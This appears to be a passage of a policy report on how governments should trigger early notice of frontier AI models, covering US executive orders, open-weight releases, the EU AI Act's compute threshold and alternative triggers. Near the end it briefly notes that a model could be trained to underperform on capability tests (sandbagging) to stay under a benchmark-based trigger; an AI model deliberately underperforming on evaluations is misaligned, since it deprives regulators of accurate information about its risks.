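The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 had no exemption for open-weight models. Companies had to report who possessed a model's weights and how they protected them, but these questions made sense for an open-weight model only until its release, because the company could no longer tell who had the weights after that. The order's list of required information also did not include whether or when a company planned to publish the weights, which officials would have needed to know to test a model before release.

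People who only downloaded a model did not have to report having it, because the duty applied to companies developing such models. The order was less clear about what a company had to do if it trained a downloaded model further, since it had no equivalent of the EU's one-third test.

No open-weight model is publicly known to have passed the general threshold of 10^26 operations while the order was in force. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-documented open-weight model from that period, used 38% of that amount. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A model with 49 billion active parameters would need 340 trillion tokens, more than nine times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. An open-weight developer could still have had to report a large computing cluster or plans for a model above the threshold.

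### Open weights under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 can apply to an open-weight model with strong cyber capabilities. But its timetable does not suit a developer that releases the weights to everyone on the same day, because such a developer makes no earlier release to trusted partners.

The developer could adapt by releasing the model in stages. For example, if it wants to publish the weights on 1 December, it could give the government access on 1 October and let selected partners use the model through an online service from 31 October. The partners would then have a month to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before anyone could download the model. The developer should keep the weights on its own servers during that month, because one leaked copy would make the later steps pointless.

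The administration appears to have avoided the problem by leaving these models out. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework exempts open-weight models made by US companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported an exemption after the White House met technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) attributes the details to people familiar with the matter. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check how the exemption works.

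The exemption fits the administration's policy of supporting American open models. It may also do little harm while those models are weaker than the best closed ones, because officials can see dangerous abilities in a closed model first. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review, according to CBS News.

However, the exemption for open-weight models is backwards if the aim is to limit danger. When two models are equally good at hacking, the government has more reason to test the one whose weights will be published, because the developer cannot withdraw them later. Under the reported framework, the government would invite only the closed model's developer to submit it for testing. An open-weight developer could still volunteer its model for testing by CAISI.

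### Left out of the preview

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies in August but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which shares Stan's concern that secrecy favours established companies.

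These are advocacy groups. Open-source developers do not appear to have made a prominent public complaint. The developers may see little reason to object to missing a briefing about a review that does not apply to them.

Developers that publish weights would still benefit from reading the rules. A developer might offer a model as an online service in June and publish its weights in September, or publish a small version and keep the large one private. It cannot tell from the press reports whether the exemption covers the June release, or which version officials would want to see. A developer that has never seen the framework would also have more to learn if the administration later dropped the exemption.

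### Why the notice has to come early

No government can effectively recall published weights, so a notice has to come early enough to leave time to test the model or prepare defences. The EU's early deadline provides some of that time. If the company in the earlier example publishes its weights on 1 September, its February notice gives the AI Office 198 days' warning, but the model is finished for only the last 85 of those days.

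Those 85 days depend on the company's plans. The company could instead publish the weights on 22 June, two weeks after training ends. Its notice does not have to give the release date or say whether the weights will be public, so the AI Office should ask about both as soon as a notice arrives. If it waits for the Model Report, it may not get the test results until the weights are public.

Testing also takes less time than fixing the problems it reveals. If officials learn that a model can break into a common type of hospital software, the software's maker has to write a fix and thousands of hospitals have to install it. The developer of a closed model can block requests to attack the software in the meantime, but once a model's weights are published, anyone with a copy can use it to attack hospitals that haven't installed the fix. Delaying the release by a few weeks could therefore prevent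 harm.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Defenders would know roughly when to expect a new model, and evaluators could object before anyone else had the weights.

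The plan would bind only companies that wanted the legal protection, which Chinese developers are unlikely to seek. The institute calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI. Many of their models appear to fall below the EU's threshold, and no American rule requires their developers to give notice. EU and US officials may first learn what those models can do by downloading them after release.

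## Is training compute a good trigger for notification?

Training compute is a good trigger for an early notice because a developer can work out the figure before the model exists. But it is an increasingly poor measure of how dangerous the model will be. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023, and the Commission has been reviewing it but has not announced a new one.

### The case for compute

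*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases its case on scaling laws, patterns that researchers have found across many training runs. Models trained with more compute usually predict text better, and models that predict text better usually do better at other tasks too. More capable models tend to pose greater risks, because criminals can do more with them and because more people rely on them and are affected when they fail.

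Training compute is also easy to calculate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared two calculations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25. Both are well above the EU threshold, so the difference would not affect Meta's duty to notify.

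Outsiders can check the declared training compute without seeing the model. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, even if it knows nothing about the customer's data or model design. Officials can also compare an estimate based on the chips with one based on the model's size, since the two normally agree to within a factor of two. If a model performs unusually well for its declared compute, officials have a reason to investigate. But Erben and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand records from cloud companies.

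A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods generally gets a weaker model. If the trigger were a test score instead, a developer could make a model do badly on that test without making it less capable.

A compute threshold also spares small developers from notification. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million. Those figures assume cheap chip rental and leave out staff and earlier experiments, which may partly explain why the Commission's estimate is higher. This protection weakens over time, because the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost less than $1 million after six and a half years.

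Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer study, and to decide on safeguards only after testing. They don't claim that compute measures danger accurately. Other laws use similar filters, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although some platforms of that size may be harmless.

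Heim and Koessler's general rule is that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, and notification easily qualifies. In the EU, however, the same compute threshold also triggers the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Heim and Koessler accept this as long as the codes of practice adjust the safeguards to each model's test results.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute as a trigger because officials can act on it before a model develops a dangerous ability, while tests can detect the ability only afterward.

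### Why the link is getting looser

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She considers the relationship between compute and risk uncertain and quick to change. Heim and Koessler agree that the relationship is loose. Compute predicts how well a model learns its training data, which predicts its abilities, which predict its risks, and each prediction can be wrong.

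Better algorithms loosen the link because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^25 FLOP with:

10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The real rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues, whose work both studies cite, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to 14 months.

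| Compute halves every | Improvement per year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

The slowest and fastest rates give answers that differ by a factor of 25. Ho's estimate also relies on models released up to 2023, so it provides little evidence about more recent methods. Erben and colleagues add that measuring efficiency in today's largest models would be prohibitively expensive, because researchers would have to repeat enormous training runs.

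Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes, can add a lot of ability for little compute. Heim and Koessler reported that training after the main run usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and recommended leaving it out of the count. That advice is now outdated, and the EU was right to count this later training. According to Erben and colleagues, about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 model went to this stage.

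Even when developers count the compute used after the main training run, the total can understate how capable a model is. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A developer might train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and add 1% for later training. The total would be 8.08 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold, but the model might perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP or more.

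Distillation has a similar effect, because the compute used to train the parent model does not count toward the distilled model's total. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train the parent and 10^24 to train a smaller model that can do many of the same tasks, and the smaller model could stay below the threshold.

A model can also give better answers without more training if it does more computing before it answers. It can write a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 5 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it writes 49,500 tokens of reasoning first, it uses a hundred times as much. The answer may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same.

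Chinese open-weight models offer some evidence that this matters in practice. The earlier estimate puts GLM-5's main training run below the EU threshold, but its successor, GLM-5.2, was only about four months behind American models in cyber ability. This evidence is weak because GLM-5.2 may have used more compute than GLM-5.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) worry that compute thresholds may lock in particular technologies and business models, according to CERRE's summary in *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*. For example, a rule that counts computing during training but ignores computing during use gives developers a reason to shift work from training to use. They wrote their paper, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, for CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft.

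### Should the threshold go up or down?

How a compute threshold should change as training becomes more efficient depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as developers need less compute to reach that ability. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise, because companies have generally used efficiency gains to build stronger models instead of cutting their spending.

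Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP and followed a fixed level of ability would fall to 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. If the training compute of the largest models grew fourfold a year, a threshold that started at the same point and followed those models would rise to 6.4 × 10^26, more than 1,700 times the first.

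The AI Act leans towards the second aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A good argument for this is that officials learn most from models that can do something new, while society may adapt to older abilities, for example by fixing the software that an older model could attack. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become safe just because a better one existed, so a rising threshold would gradually exclude models that still deserve attention.

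### How many models pass each threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts the number of models above each threshold up to 2028. Its method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 in Epoch AI's database. The high figures in the table are the 95th percentile, so the forecast gives a 5% chance of a larger number. The 2026 figures are derived from the paper's yearly growth rates.

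| End of year | Above 10^25, median | Above 10^25, high | Above 10^26, median | Above 10^26, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | about 27 | not given | not given |
| 2026 | about 77 | about 119 | not given | not given |
| 2028 | 165 | 306 | 81 | 148 |

Erben and colleagues also used Epoch's data to forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to be useful for planning. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. That fits the first forecast better than the top of the second.

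There does not appear to be a reliable public count for 2026. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) found that most well-known commercial developers did not disclose their training compute, so outsiders had to estimate it. The paper lists estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. The forecasts also count models cumulatively, including some that companies may have withdrawn, and many of the models can come from a single company.

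The median forecast is that about 48 models will pass 10^25 in 2028, or nearly one a week. The AI Office could easily read that many short notices, but evaluating every model would be much harder, because a thorough evaluation of one model could occupy several of the office's roughly 72 compliance and safety staff for weeks.

### The Commission's review

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. This wording seems to require the Commission to act once the number is out of date, but lets it decide when that is. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, and says it could change the number or add further thresholds.

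The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change the threshold. Heim and Koessler find the hardware example confusing, because cheaper computing does not make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable. It only means that more companies can afford to train one, which is a reason to consider their costs and the regulator's workload.

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), assembled a pool of outside experts to advise on these questions between September 2024 and June 2025. The experts produced six studies on subjects including high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and a model's reach (how widely people use it). The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

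In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the AI Office could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought the existing threshold would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Lennart Heim co-wrote both this study and the 2024 paper, so the two are not independent support for compute thresholds.

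They compared three ways to keep the number current:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute | It adjusts automatically | Developers cannot plan around it, and a leading company could move it by choosing what to disclose |
| Review it at fixed intervals | Officials have time to consult experts and companies | Companies can time their projects around the review, and a sudden advance may come between reviews |
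| Let a permanent expert body adjust it as needed | Officials can respond quickly and build up knowledge | It needs more staff, and companies may face unexpected duties |

The study leans towards a permanent body and suggests formal reviews twice a year. To make changes to the threshold less disruptive, it proposes that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. A company planning a six-month training run could then judge whether it is likely to be covered when the run ends.

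If the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, the company in the earlier EU example, with its model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer have to notify the Commission. Neither would the developer of any open-weight model in the previous section's table, unless the Commission designated the model. This is a serious drawback, because early notice is most useful for open-weight models. The relief for the AI Office might also be brief, since the median forecast for models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 is 81, about the same as the figure for 10^25 at the end of 2026.

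A better compromise would be to keep 10^25 as the threshold for notification and set a higher one for the heavier duties. The Commission probably could not do this alone, because the Act applies both requirements to the same class of models. It could partly achieve this by requiring less from providers of the weaker models in that class.

In July 2025, before the duties began, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

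LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, based on an internal note, that the Commission made the threshold review a priority for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission still had not committed to a new number, according to Bertuzzi. In May its website described the threshold as "currently under review", and the Omnibus passed that summer did not change it. The Commission does not appear to have announced a result since, so developers still have to use 10^25.

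### Comparing the alternatives

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that any threshold is a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. A good trigger for notification should be known before training, hard to evade, closely tied to risk and open to outside checks. No option does well on all four. Heim and Koessler rated compute and capability tests on these and other criteria, but did not rate revenue or designation.

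| Trigger | Known before training? | Hard to evade? | Tied to risk? | Open to outside checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Mostly | Loosely | Yes, through records of chip use |
| Capability benchmark | No | No, because a developer can aim for a low score | More closely | Partly, with access to the model |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Yes | Fairly, if it covers the whole corporate group | Weakly | Yes, through audited accounts |
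| Threshold relative to the best models | Only if an authority publishes the number | Mostly | Loosely, but it keeps up with new models | Only if officials can verify the leading models' figures |
| Designation case by case | No | Yes, once officials know about the model | Closely, if they have good evidence | Yes, if officials publish reasons or a court reviews them |

A capability benchmark is a closer measure of danger than training compute, but the developer has to train the model before running it. In the EU example, officials would get at most 85 days' warning instead of 198 if notification had to wait for a finished model.

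Test scores are also easier to manipulate than training compute. A developer could choose favourable tests, or train a model to underperform on the relevant ones (sandbagging). Small changes in the wording of a question can also alter the score. A classified benchmark, like the one under Executive Order 14409, is harder to manipulate.

Public benchmarks also become less useful over time, because a test stops distinguishing between new models once most of them get nearly full marks. Partly for this reason, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute for now, but it also asks for a capability-based alternative that providers could choose.

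Some researchers have proposed a measure called effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. If a developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of a reference year, the effective compute would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This would address part of Hooker's objection. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure the improvement, and the result depends on which test they use. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to rely on effective compute yet.

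**Revenue or spending** is easy to check and hard to hide for long. California uses revenue to single out the largest frontier developers. A company-wide trigger could also cover a small but capable model that a large company made by distillation. But revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A revenue trigger could miss a very dangerous model trained by a new company with $2 billion from investors and no customers, while requiring a large company to send a notice for a harmless one. Spending on computing would be a better test, though it would have many of the same weaknesses as training compute.

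**A relative threshold** would not go out of date, but developers need to know where it is. Suppose the rule covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one. If the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a company planning to use 7 × 10^25 must notify. If a rival then reveals a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the company no longer has to. An authority could prevent unexpected changes by publishing a fixed number every six months, but it would still need reliable compute figures from the companies with the largest models, and many of them keep those figures secret.

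**Designation** is the best way to deal with a dangerous model trained with little compute, because officials can consider everything they know about it. But it is circular as a trigger for notification, because officials have to know about a model before they can designate it.

Designation by officials is also harder for companies to predict, because it depends on how risky officials judge a model to be, whereas a company can calculate whether its plan exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act has made systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category.
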